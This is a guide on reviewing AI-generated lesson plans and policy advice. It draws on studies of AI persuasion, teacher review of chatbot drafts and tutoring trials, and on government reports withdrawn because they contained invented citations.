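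The conversations also affected how much people gave to charity. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

These results don't transfer directly to a staff meeting. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, the participants were online volunteers, and colleagues who know and trust each other may persuade one another better than strangers do. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again five to ten months later. But a school decides about September classes on the day of the meeting, when the effect is strongest. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little, as the AI still led by 5.4 points with relatively well-informed participants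 and 7.0 with less informed ones.

### Why winning an argument is weak evidence

Winning a debate is evidence for a suggestion only if good suggestions are more likely to win than bad ones. Suppose an AI argues for mixed classes, and it wins 80% of its debates when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. A head teacher who thought beforehand that mixed classes had a 50% chance of being the better choice should raise that to 53% if the AI wins. In the physics and probability experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback found a consistently wrong model about as persuasive as an accurate one, so a win would have given them no evidence that the model was right.

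The school needs to check the AI's claims against sources outside the chat, because the AI can argue well for a claim that is false. If the AI writes that attainment rose in schools that adopted mixed classes, the deputy head can look up the study and check how many schools it covered and whether they also hired more teachers. She only has to check claims that would change the decision, and there are usually few of these.

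A human opponent may know that two maths teachers are leaving, will still be at the school if the plan fails, and can notice that the AI has changed the subject. The format should not require her to be more eloquent than the AI, because she usually won't be. Limiting the AI's arguments to the length of a human's removes much of its advantage, but at that length it still matched the coached debaters, who were far more persuasive than ordinary people.

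Outside experts can give a first view too. In one of Helming and Marsh's example scenes, a manager plans to ask experts for their own proposals before discussing the AI-assisted shortlist with them.

### A 20-minute debate for three people and one AI

The format below combines these methods. The owner, who for the maths sets is the head teacher, asks questions and decides. The checker argues against the suggestion and should be someone who really doubts it, such as the head of maths. The chair, who could be the deputy head, keeps time, types the messages to the AI and opens sources, but does not take a side. The AI argues for its suggestion.

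Before the meeting, each person writes down their initial view without consulting a chatbot. The chair runs the swap test and asks the AI for its three strongest claims, each with a source, in no more than 150 words. The 20 minutes do not include this preparation.

| Minutes | Who speaks | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Everyone, the most junior first | Give their first view in one sentence, with one fact the others may not know |
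| 2–4 | The AI | Presents its three claims, which everyone reads in silence |
| 4–8 | The checker | Attacks the most important assumption and proposes another option |
| 8–11 | The AI | Replies in 100 words, then makes the best case for the checker's option in another 100 |
| 11–16 | The owner and the chair | The owner asks questions while the chair opens the source for the claim that matters most |
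| 16–18 | The checker | States the strongest objection that remains |
| 18–20 | The owner | Decides and gives a reason, which the chair writes down |

The checker speaks after the AI so that the last argument before the decision comes from a person. The owner will not have time for every question, but these are worth having on paper:

- Which assumption would reverse the recommendation if it were false?
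- What did the source measure, and were the people or places in it like ours?
- Where has someone tried this without success, and why did it fail?
- Who would be worse off, and has anyone asked them?
- What would we do if this option did not exist?
- If the AI has changed its position, which new fact or error led to the change?

The debate closes after 20 minutes, regardless of who seems to be winning. Nobody votes. The owner may accept the suggestion only if the chair has confirmed the most important claim from a source outside the chat, and the owner can state the checker's strongest objection in words the checker accepts and then answer it. An argument does not count in the AI's favour just because no one had time to reply to it.

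If either condition fails, the owner rejects the suggestion, chooses a smaller step that is easy to reverse, or names one fact to find, who will find it, and a date for deciding. The existing arrangement stays in place until then, unless keeping it is more dangerous than changing it. In the maths sets example, the chair might find that the AI's main source covered schools with a second adult in every maths lesson. The head could then keep the sets for most pupils, try mixed teaching with two classes for a term, and ask the head of maths to choose the test that will show whether it worked.

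## Reviewing a lesson that an AI recommends

A single lesson rarely justifies a meeting of three people. It still needs a full review, but the teacher can usually do that alone, in eight steps:

1. Before opening the chatbot, write down what pupils should be able to do by the end and the mistakes they are most likely to make.
2. Read the whole plan once without changing it, and note what pupils actually do in each part.
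3. Check the content. Work out every answer before looking at the answer key, and look up any fact you can't confirm yourself.
4. Check the fit to the class, including time, materials, what pupils already know, and whether the lesson would reveal the mistakes from step 1.
5. Compare the plan with an existing lesson on the same topic.
6. Accept, change or reject the plan, and write down why.
7. Teach the lesson, watching the part you were least sure about.
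8. Note what happened, and keep the note with the plan, the date and the name of the AI model.

The first and fifth steps give the teacher something outside the plan to compare it with.

### One lesson with two planted flaws

*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an AI-drafted lesson on the reflection of light for Grade 10 pupils in the Indian state of Karnataka. The example below uses the same topic and materials (small mirrors, a spoon and a torch) but adds two deliberate flaws, one in the facts and one in the teaching.

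Suppose a science teacher needs a lesson on flat mirrors for 34 fifteen-year-olds. She writes that pupils should be able to predict where a ray of light goes after it hits the mirror and say where an object's image appears. She expects some pupils to measure the ray's angle from the mirror's surface, although physicists measure it from the normal, an imaginary line at right angles to the surface. She expects others to think the image sits on the glass, when it is as far behind the mirror as the object is in front.

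Writing the aim without the AI's help is worthwhile. For the real lesson, the model drafted three broad objectives, such as understanding the concept of reflection. The reviewer wrote a list of seven, adding the position of the image and the difference between two kinds of curved mirror. Reviewers on that project found that after they improved the objectives, the AI's lesson plans often needed few changes.

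In the chatbot's plan, pupils look at themselves in both sides of a spoon, copy down the law of reflection, shine a torch at a mirror and answer six questions. The teacher's aim is for pupils to predict, but her notes on what they do include "copy", "measure" and "answer" several times and never "predict".

She then works through the questions with the answer key covered. Question 5 asks how far a girl is from her image if she stands 2 metres in front of a flat mirror. The teacher gets 4 metres, because the image is 2 metres behind the glass, but the key gives 2 metres, which is the factual flaw. It does more harm than an ordinary misprint, because a pupil who thinks the image is on the glass would also answer 2 metres and be marked correct.

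The teacher checks the fit to her class by imagining a pupil who measures angles from the surface of the mirror, and answering the other questions as that pupil would. She gets them all right, because every ray in the plan hits the mirror at 45°, and a ray 45° from the surface is also 45° from the normal. So the questions would not expose the pupil's mistake. Checking the facts would not have revealed this flaw, because all the diagrams are correct. She redraws two rays at 30° to the surface. The right answer for those rays is now 60°, and a pupil who measures from the wrong line will write 30°.

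A question can reveal a misconception only if pupils who hold it give a different answer from those who don't. The British maths platform Eedi builds its multiple-choice questions this way. Eedi's *Launched* explains that each question has three wrong answers, each corresponding to a specific misconception.

The teacher next takes out last year's lesson. It had a dull worksheet and no spoon, but pupils drew where they thought the ray would go before anyone switched on the torch. She moves that task into the new plan, before the point where it introduces the law.

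A teacher who compares two lessons part by part can combine the best of each. Sarkar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Feedback to Choice*, asked experienced maths teachers to compare pairs of lesson plans without knowing who or what had written them. The 16 teachers who finished judged 529 pairs, choosing separately between the warm-ups, the main tasks, the closing activities and the plans as a whole. When one plan came from a curriculum designer and the other from GPT-4, they preferred the designer's 58.7% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so this percentage is a poor guide to current chatbots. A teacher who compares a chatbot's plan with her own knows which is hers and may favour it, so a colleague who sees both without names can give a fairer opinion.

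The teacher decides to use the plan with changes, and writes a decision record:

> An AI (model and date) drafted this reflection lesson. I kept the spoon starter and the torch activity, and corrected the answer to question 5 from 2 m to 4 m. I set two rays at 30° to the mirror instead of 45°, because at 45° pupils who measure from the wrong line still get the right answer. I added last year's prediction task and dropped the homework, which repeated the questions.

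At the end of the lesson she asks the 34 pupils to find the angle of reflection for a ray that meets the mirror's surface at 20°. Nine write 20° instead of 70°. She notes this on the plan, with a reminder to draw the normal before the torch activity next time. She can't tell from this result whether the AI's plan worked better than last year's lesson, because she did not ask last year's class the same question.

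### Flaws that a fact check misses

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) examined AI-written civics lessons for weaknesses in teaching and coverage. In August 2024 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for lessons on each of the 53 topics in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. They made two requests per topic, one for a lesson plan and one for a "highly interactive" plan. They kept the requests short because most of the ten history teachers they consulted said they would do the same. The chatbots produced 310 plans with 2,230 activities.

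The researchers sorted the activities with Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. In 45% of the activities, pupils only had to recall information or listen to the teacher. Just 10% required them to analyse, evaluate or create. Some activities used the word "analyze" when pupils only had to explain or apply what they had heard, so a teacher who judges a plan by its verbs will overrate it. Asking for a highly interactive lesson made little difference.

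Gemini wrote the most demanding tasks, but it put about half of them in the optional extensions at the end. A teacher who runs out of time would lose these first.

The plans also left out important material. One ChatGPT plan covered equal protection for race, gender and disability without mentioning the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 or any disability rights activist. Plans on citizens' rights did not cover when Black Americans and Indigenous people became citizens. Every statement in such a plan can be true, so a teacher has to compare the plan with a textbook chapter or her own list of topics to see what is missing.

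Across all the plans, 94% of the activities contained no multicultural content, which the researchers defined as material on topics such as civil rights and the experiences of marginalised groups. This is less serious than it sounds, because the figure counts single activities, and few teachers would expect every warm-up to include such material. Some recall is also necessary, since pupils can't evaluate a court ruling they know nothing about. The researchers didn't compare the AI's lessons with lessons written by teachers, although they cite earlier studies that found similar weaknesses in lessons sold online. Newer models or more detailed requests may give better results, which a teacher can check by sorting the activities in her own chatbot's plan in the same way.

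### Two stages of review in Karnataka

Shiksha Copilot, the tool that produced the reflection lesson, divides the work of checking plans between subject specialists, called curators, and the teachers who use the plans, so that each teacher does not have to check the same plan from the beginning. Dennison and colleagues studied the tool in government schools in Karnataka between December 2024 and March 2025, with 23 curators and 1,043 teachers.

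A language model first drafted the learning objectives for a topic, using the state textbook, and a curator corrected them. The model then wrote a lesson plan in English from the corrected objectives. A curator reviewed this plan one block (such as an activity or a set of questions) at a time. A second model translated the plan into Kannada, the main language of the state, and a Kannada-speaking curator reviewed the translation. Teachers could then make their own copies and adapt them.

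| What people reviewed | How much they changed | What they mostly found |
|---|---|---|
| Learning objectives | Extensive edits, with no overall figure | Shallow objectives that left out key ideas |
| English plans | 4.1% of 7,744 blocks | Formatting faults, and wrong answers in multiple-choice questions |
| Kannada translations | 94.4% of the blocks in 26 plans | Literal phrasing and unsuitable terms |
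| Teachers' own copies | 1.5% of about 5,500 plans | Mismatches with their classes, which they mostly dealt with outside the tool |

Fewer than a third of the edits to the English plans concerned content, so curators corrected the content of only about 1.2% of the blocks. As in the Tutoria study, the edit rate doesn't measure how many errors curators missed, and the researchers didn't plant any errors to test this. Only one curator reviewed each plan, and individual curators edited between 0% and about 17% of blocks. Edit rates varied more between curators than between subjects.

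The Kannada plans had a different problem. Their teaching structure was largely sound, but the translation model wrote "glasses" where a science lesson needed "mirrors", and "freedom fight" where textbooks have "freedom struggle". The curator who approved the English version could not have prevented these mistakes. A school that translates AI-written lessons into another language needs a second review by someone who teaches the subject in that language.

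Teachers noticed problems that curators could not have known about. Some found that tasks for "beginners" required number skills their pupils were still learning. Others had pupils who didn't recognise examples from distant parts of the state. Many of the 22 teachers interviewed said they adapted plans in their heads, adding ideas from training sessions, colleagues and WhatsApp groups. This could explain why so few edited their copies, but the interviews don't show how often teachers did this or whether anyone caught errors this way.

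Many plans also served to meet the authorities' requirement that teachers submit written lesson plans. These had taken teachers 45 to 90 minutes each, and with the tool most finished in under 15. About 61% of users logged on for one day only, typically to produce their plans for the whole term. Each document included the teacher's name, which helped teachers show officials that they had created it. Some officials still insisted on handwritten plans because they believed that copying by hand made teachers engage with the content. A plan written to meet the requirement may never have been used in a lesson, so the number of plans that teachers produced does not show how many they reviewed for use in class.

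The 406 teachers who completed surveys before and after the project reported spending about two hours less per week on lesson planning. Their stress from teaching demands fell by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale. Teachers and their mentors also described more classroom activities and less lecturing. In one English lesson, for example, pupils clapped at consonant sounds and tapped their heads at vowels.

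These changes are encouraging but uncertain. The study had no comparison group, most teachers did not complete both surveys, and the researchers did not measure what pupils learned. Routine administration still took up teaching time, and one teacher described a school where three staff covered seven classes.

### Tutors who reviewed every message

A tutor in a live chat has less time to review a suggestion than a teacher planning a lesson, because a pupil is waiting for the reply. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this kind of review with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a Google language model adapted for teaching. In May and June 2025, it drafted messages for maths tutoring on Eedi's platform, where 17 qualified teachers were the tutors.

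Whenever pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a pre-written hint and the others entered a text chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a tutor working alone or to LearnLM with a tutor reviewing its drafts. The reviewing tutor could approve, edit or replace each draft, and had to revise it until she would be satisfied to send it as her own.

Tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unedited, close to the rate for written feedback in the Tutoria study. They changed the other 926 for these main reasons:

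- 44.3% of the edits adjusted the pace, usually to let a pupil who had found the answer move on.
- 33.6% made the facts or context clearer.
- 19.5% changed the tone, for instance by making a message more personal.

Nearly two-thirds of the edits dealt with how a message would affect the pupil. One tutor said she overrode the draft because pupils often became frustrated and lost interest in the question.

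Both kinds of tutoring helped pupils correct their immediate mistake over 90% of the time. Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a supervised chat with LearnLM, 60.7% after a chat with a tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint.

The difference between the two kinds of tutoring is 5.5 percentage points in favour of supervised LearnLM. According to the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), so it could be zero or slightly favour the tutors working alone. The same model gives a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better by any amount.

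The Mr Barton Maths Podcast suggests that LearnLM did well because it kept asking pupils to explain their thinking, while tutors who were short of time rushed this stage. If that is right, the tutors' most common edit may have removed some of the benefit. The edit may also have kept frustrated pupils from giving up, and the trial can't separate these effects.

### Why the trial cannot show what supervision added

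Tutors in the trial reviewed every LearnLM message before pupils received it. The 66.2% is therefore a result of the model and the tutor together. Pupils might have done worse, equally well, or better without the tutors' edits. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* conclude from the results that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", but the trial didn't test this.

The same notes describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which gives a human tutor three suggested replies to choose from, edit or regenerate. Among 1,000 elementary school pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain reached nine points for pupils whose tutors were less experienced or lower-rated. Because the trial compared tutors with and without the tool, it measured the AI's contribution but not the tutor's. Measuring the tutor's contribution would require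 a group of pupils who used the AI alone.

The LearnLM trial's error count has a related problem. The researchers report five factual errors in 3,617 drafts (0.1%), including one in which LearnLM misstated which answer the pupil had chosen. The tutors found these five when they reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten. The researchers describe no similar check of the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged, so the count would leave out any error that a tutor missed when approving a draft.

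The 0.1% figure is therefore accurate only if the tutors missed nothing. Suppose they caught 44% of the factual errors, the same share of planted errors that experts caught in the *EduPanel* experiment. The five errors they caught would then be out of about eleven, and the other six would have reached pupils. Maths tutors checking short messages may well have done better. A second tutor could have estimated how many errors the first tutors missed by rechecking a random sample of the approved drafts.

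The results are also limited in how far they apply to lesson planning because LearnLM received the question, the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's probable misconception, whereas a chatbot that plans a history lesson usually gets only a topic. Tutors alternated between working alone and supervising LearnLM, and some said they had learned new ways of questioning from its drafts. If they used these when working alone, the comparison understates LearnLM's advantage.

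Eedi has since run a larger trial, again with Google DeepMind. The registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), gives a target of about 1,200 pupils, and Eedi later reported 1,525 in ten schools. Each pupil was to receive one kind of support throughout the trial and take a standardised maths test before and after it, which should give better evidence of lasting learning. The two AI groups differ in how much information the model gets about the pupil. Tutors review every message in both groups, so this trial can't measure the effect of supervision either.

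Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none appear to be public as of early October. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes another trial of Eedi's tutoring, planned for about 5,900 pupils in the 2026–27 school year.

### Review by colleagues

In most schools, the closest practice to debating a human adviser is having a colleague review a lesson. In lesson study, which began in Japan, several teachers plan a lesson together. One teaches it while the others watch the pupils, and then the group discusses the lesson and revises the plan. In coaching, an experienced teacher discusses lessons with a colleague and often watches that colleague teach.

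In both practices, someone can ask why the lesson is designed as it is and then check those reasons against what happens in class. A chatbot can explain why it set every ray at 45°, and it may even agree that this was a mistake. But someone has to tell it that nine pupils measured from the wrong line.

A science department could adapt lesson study by choosing one AI-drafted lesson each month that several of its teachers will use. Before reading the plan, each teacher writes down the mistakes they expect pupils to make. The teacher who asked for the lesson then explains what she changed, and a colleague argues for last year's version. When she teaches the lesson, two colleagues each watch three pupils and write down how those pupils work through its questions on angles. At the next meeting, the group corrects the shared copy of the plan.

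Colleagues can criticise an AI's draft without offending anyone, but this is harder once the teacher has added her own ideas. The group can therefore discuss the original draft first and her changes afterwards.

The shared copy matters because corrections otherwise stay with whoever made them. In Karnataka, teachers wanted to pool activities that had worked in their classrooms, but the tool let them edit only their own copies. Dennison and colleagues propose that a correction by one user should reach all later users, and that teachers should do this work through existing networks, such as the regular meetings of teachers from neighbouring schools. They did not test either idea.

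In an international survey from 2013, teachers who took part in collaborative training reported more small-group teaching and greater job satisfaction. The survey predates chatbots and shows only a correlation, so it is weak evidence that teachers catch more of an AI's errors when they work with colleagues.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If the department saves the reflection lesson with the wrong answer to question 5, every class will get that answer, and each teacher may assume that another has checked the key. The shared copy should name the person who worked out the answers and list the classes that have been taught the lesson. A teacher who uses it later still has to check whether it suits her own pupils.

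## Reviewing AI advice in a policy brief

A teacher who misses a flaw in a lesson may see it in class the same week, but a policy may take years to show results. A policy brief also passes from an official to a manager, then to senior staff and finally to a minister, and each reader usually knows less than the one before about how the advice came about. The official therefore has to challenge the AI's suggestions early and leave a record that the others can check.

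Helming and Marsh set out a procedure for reviewing AI advice in a policy brief in their AlgorithmWatch guidelines of June 2026. Their example is a fictional transport department whose minister wants to reduce peak-hour congestion in city centres within five years while balancing the interests of different groups.

### Two defensible answers that lead to different policies

An official asks a chatbot for the best approach to urban traffic congestion. The chatbot might recommend congestion pricing, which charges drivers to enter busy areas, saying it is the most efficient solution because it cuts peak-hour traffic by 15–25% and raises money for public transport. Or it might recommend expanding public transport, saying this deals with the root cause and serves people of all incomes.

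Helming and Marsh describe both answers as factually defensible. But "best" means efficient in the first answer and fair in the second. A minister would probably introduce a charge after reading a brief based on the first answer, or buy buses and trains after reading one based on the second.

Suppose the charge is £5 a day and a commuter drives into the city 220 days a year. She pays £1,100, which is 5.5% of a £20,000 salary but only 1.1% of a £100,000 one. The first answer leaves out this difference but doesn't contradict it. The second answer has a gap too, since a railway line that takes eight years to build would miss the minister's five-year target. An official who checked only whether the statements were true could miss both problems.

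### The seven steps

The procedure covers a whole piece of work, such as a brief, so officials don't have to repeat it for every prompt:

1. Scope: decide whether the chatbot could affect the goal, whose interests matter most, the account of causes, the options or the reasons for the recommendation. If it could, or if you are unsure, continue.
2. Owner and checker: name one person who answers for what the brief takes from the chatbot and another who will check this.
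3. Known risks: make sure both people know how a chatbot can steer a conclusion, for instance by telling users what they want to hear.
4. Challenge: the owner varies the questions and looks for other views and evidence without using AI.
5. Record: the owner notes what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or doubted, and which other framings or options it explored.
6. Check: the checker looks for evidence that the owner really challenged the chatbot and changed the brief where necessary. If the evidence is missing, the owner goes back to step 4.
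7. Team evaluation: every so often, the team examines a sample of briefs with their records and updates its guidance.

Using a chatbot to copy figures from documents into a table is usually out of scope, though someone still has to check the figures. If the official then asks the chatbot which figures matter most, she has to go back to the first step.

### From a list of stakeholders to the minister's brief

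In the example, an official called Alex is responsible for the brief and a manager called Morgan checks it. Alex is new to the topic and hopes a chatbot will identify the key issues quickly. Morgan warns that the chatbot's choice of issues could set the direction for the rest of the research.

Alex therefore starts without AI. Alex uses papers the department already has to list the main groups affected, their interests and the likely trade-offs, and sends the list to Morgan. The list is a first view of the whole problem, which Morgan can later compare with the finished brief.

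Alex and a junior colleague, Sam, then ask the chatbot the general question, and it recommends congestion pricing. When they ask how to reduce congestion while limiting costs for low-income commuters, it recommends public transport. They repeat the question for each group on the list, ask for several ranked solutions with sources, and put the results in a table for Morgan. They also ask which groups the list leaves out, and mark every addition they make after using the chatbot.

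The options that come up repeatedly form a shortlist. Alex notices that they have asked the AI only for arguments in favour, so they now ask it for criticism from the point of view of small business owners and commuters. If this produces an argument Alex had not considered, Alex has to change the shortlist or write down why it stays the same.

Alex also picks out the claims that would change the recommendation if they were wrong, including the 15–25% figure, and plans to send them to the department's analysts. Sam suggests letting one or more chatbots check them first. Alex agrees but asks the chatbots to judge each claim with and without its source named, to see whether the name affects their answers. This is a reasonable test for bias, but it can't confirm the figure, because several chatbots may have learned the same mistake, so the analysts still have to check it.

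Morgan likes the range of prompts but thinks the chatbot may have influenced the shortlist too much. The sources also show that the answers rest mainly on international data. Morgan suggests asking about the department's own cities and using its internal polling and research. An expert roundtable will then propose solutions before seeing the shortlist.

The brief could then present a charge and a public-transport plan to the minister side by side, stating for each who pays, who benefits and what would be in place after five years. The minister would then decide how to weigh efficiency against fairness, instead of accepting a choice that resulted from the wording of a prompt.

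The team's periodic evaluation can reveal patterns that Morgan would not see in a single brief. In the example, the team lead samples six traffic briefs and their records. Most of the chatbot answers start with congestion pricing, sometimes even when the prompt mentions fairness. Retailers and disability groups appear only when someone asks about them. The team adds a list of groups and a warning about claims of "efficiency" and "consensus" to its guidance. These findings are invented, so a real department would have to look for its own patterns. The guidelines illustrate the procedure but do not test whether it leads to better briefs.

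### A sample decision record

Helming and Marsh do not require a fixed template. A record for the traffic brief could look like this, with invented details:

> Alex (owner) used a chatbot (name and version) on 8–10 June for the congestion brief, and Morgan is the checker. The chatbot suggested the first shortlist, which was a charge, more buses and more expensive parking. It also added delivery firms to our list of groups. We kept the charge as an option. Analysts opened both sources for the 15–25% figure and found that it refers to the number of cars, not delays. We now state this in the brief. We rejected the claim that economists agree on a charge because we found no source for it. We asked again on behalf of low-income commuters, shops and disabled passengers, and added cheaper bus fares as a fourth option. We still don't know whether the figure applies to cities without a metro, and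 the roundtable will discuss this on 24 June.

Morgan can see from this record that the challenge changed the brief. A note saying "AI output reviewed and found accurate" would be quicker to write but would not show what anyone had reviewed. The guidelines advise checkers to send back work that lacks a minimal trace of the prompts, checks and changes.

A record can also make a review look more thorough than it was, especially if the owner writes it from memory at the end. Morgan could guard against this by picking one line and asking for the evidence, such as the page where the analysts found the 15–25% figure.

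### Checking facts, sources and framing separately

A brief can pass one of these checks and fail another, so it helps to do them separately.

| Check | Questions | Example from the traffic brief |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is the statement true, and does it measure what matters? | Does 15–25% refer to cars or delays, and in which cities? |
| Sources | Does the source exist, and does it support the statement? | Can we open the report and find the figure in it? |
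| Framing | Whose interests does the brief favour, and which options are missing? | Who pays the charge, and could later delivery hours also reduce traffic? |

A brief may cite an invented source for a true statement, or a real source that contains nothing about it. Even with accurate figures and sound sources, a brief can leave out the people who would pay for the policy.

The first of two stages in checking a source is to find out whether it exists. South Africa's draft AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026, cited an article by Burman and Sewpersadh in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, volume 41, issue 2, pages 207–217. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* lists it among six references that a letter of complaint identified as invented. Editors at this journal and two others confirmed that the articles cited from their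 journals had never appeared, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. Because the journal itself is real, the checker has to look for the article in that issue's contents list.

The second stage is to open the source and find the passage that supports the statement. The checker should use the original rather than copy a reference from another article's bibliography. The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* that found that 2.6% of academic papers from 2025 contained at least one possibly invented citation, up from 0.3% in 2024.

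Checking a sample of references is better than checking none. The South African draft had 67 references, at least six of them invented. If exactly six were invented, a reviewer who looked up ten at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one, and looking up 20 would have raised that to 89%. Finding one invented reference is reason enough to check all the others. References that support a decisive claim need checking even if they aren't in the sample.

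No journal gives the right framing for a brief, but the checker can compare the brief with the first list of groups and ask why any are missing. She can also ask for an option that the chatbot never suggested, such as later delivery hours or no change. A swap test can help her see whether the official's stated preference affected the recommendation. Every brief has some framing, so the aim is to make it visible to the minister.

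### What AI advice on Romanian laws left out

A chatbot is more likely to leave out the reasons behind a policy when those reasons are local. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) tested six language models on 15 Romanian law proposals, each of which had an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. They gave the models a description of the legal changes, without the memorandum, and asked them to write the most likely explanation. Each model did this five times per proposal, producing 450 texts. Another language model then scored how closely each text matched the official memorandum, on a scale from 1 to 5.

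Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. The models did best on proposals that implemented EU directives or changed procedures, averaging 4.53. They averaged 3.93 on a proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution. For proposals like this, the models tended to give plausible general reasons instead of the actual political ones.

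Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right kind of argument but supported it with invented article numbers, wrong dates or false references to institutions. It scored 4.45 for covering the official arguments and 4.09 for getting the facts to match. Lucau and Voicu suspect that legislators' staff would be less likely to check the details because the text looks competent, but they did not test this.

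The scores are a rough measure. The scoring model never gave less than 3 and tended to score longer texts higher, which may have favoured the three leading models because they wrote much more than the others. Fifteen proposals is also a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models.

A high score also doesn't mean that the advice was good. The official memorandum presents the case that a proposal's supporters chose to make, and it may leave out their real motives or the best objections. A model that reproduced it perfectly would leave them out too. The test measures how well a model can guess the official reasons, but a legislator also needs to know what is wrong with those reasons.

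For the traffic brief, this suggests that a chatbot may explain congestion charges well but lack local facts, such as that a city's only bus depot is about to close or that its mayor has promised not to charge drivers. Officials have to supply these facts themselves or ask the people who know them.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The news site News24 then reported that the policy cited sources that did not exist. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, announced on 26 April that he was withdrawing it. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal followed on 12 June.

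It would be easy to assume that nobody had reviewed the draft. Statements by Malatsi and his department's director-general give a more specific account:

- Malatsi said that he had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards, as Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reports.
- He told members of parliament in May that the content had raised no suspicion of undeclared AI use, but that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". ITWeb quotes him as adding that the department had no internal system for verifying AI use.
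- The director-general told the same meeting that, according to officials, they had used ChatGPT to edit the document.
- Malatsi also told parliament that nobody had disclosed the use of AI, and that the department discovered the problem only after the press reported it, according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*.

On this account, the minister reviewed the substance, but the first stage of the source check was missing. The statements don't show whether an official looked up some of the references, or what Cabinet members examined before they approved the draft. *Malatsi vows to finalise SA's AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2025) reports the minister's description of the usual stages, which include public comment, the department's own channels, a Cabinet cluster and Cabinet. A document can pass through all of them without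 anyone opening a source, especially if each group assumes an earlier one did.

It is also unclear how the invented references got into the draft. In his withdrawal statement, reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, Malatsi called unverified AI citations the "most plausible explanation". By the May meeting, the department had traced the references to their origin and suspended two officials as a precaution, but it was still investigating.

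People outside the government checked the policy's sources, which the government had not done. In *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight*, McCrindle recalls that he had asked for more time to comment on the policy when he heard that it cited a fictitious journal. He looked more closely at the reference list and found six sources that seemed invented.

The invented sources may have damaged more than the bibliography. Malatsi told parliament that much of the policy's substance had not been widely contested before the press report. But Daily Maverick's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* (2026) links the invented sources to three of the policy's main parts. It describes one that supported the rules for high-risk AI and is not among the six in the letter, so the true number of invented sources may be higher.

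A panel of experts is now advising on the redraft. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the panel's tasks include finding verified sources to replace the invented ones. This is risky because someone looking for a real paper to support an existing sentence may ignore papers that contradict it. It would be safer to delete the invented source, see what the evidence shows and then decide whether to keep the sentence. The panel can do this because it also has to judge whether the policy's positions are sound. The department had planned to publish the new draft for comment in January 2027, but *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the redraft has been delayed until March.

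### Newfoundland's Education Accord and Deloitte's Australian report

In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities. Two education professors had led the work for 18 months. The following month, Radio-Canada found at least 15 fake citations, apparently generated by AI, in the 418-page document, and the government took the document off its website.

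The professors said they didn't know where the errors arose and could only assume it happened in government. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the education department later called the AI-generated citations unacceptable and hired an outside firm to check every reference. The department did not say in its statement who added the citations or what review took place before publication.

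If the professors are right, the citations were added after they finished their draft, so even a perfect check of that draft would have missed them. Someone has to check the version the government will publish. A named person responsible for that version who compared its reference list with the one in the professors' draft would notice any additions and could ask where they came from.

The consulting firm Deloitte produced a 237-page report on welfare for the Australian government, published in July 2025. A researcher found that the report cited nonexistent papers and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the firm disclosed in a revised version that it had used a generative AI system. The firm also had to refund part of the $290,000 fee.

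The papers failed the first stage of the source check because nobody could have opened them. Checking the quotation required the second stage, which is to search the judgment for the exact words. Deloitte disclosed its use of AI in the revised version, too late to help officials who had already received the original. Neither the disclosure nor the refund shows what checks the firm or the government made before publication.

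Deloitte wrote that its corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Newfoundland's education minister at the time made a similar claim about the Accord. Such claims can be true, because a writer may reach a conclusion on good evidence and add a bad reference later. Deloitte's Canadian firm made the same claim about a health report for Newfoundland, although The Independent had found that the report used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness, according to Paoli. Reviewers should check these claims by removing every invented source and seeing whether the remaining evidence still supports each recommendation.

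### How a minister can tell what came from an AI

A minister can't reliably tell from the text whether a chatbot wrote it, because officials and chatbots can both write fluent, general prose. The software occasionally leaves a trace. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that the *Washington Post* found a marker from OpenAI's citations in dozens of footnotes in a White House report on children's health. But anyone who notices such a marker can delete it, so a document without one may still contain AI-written text.

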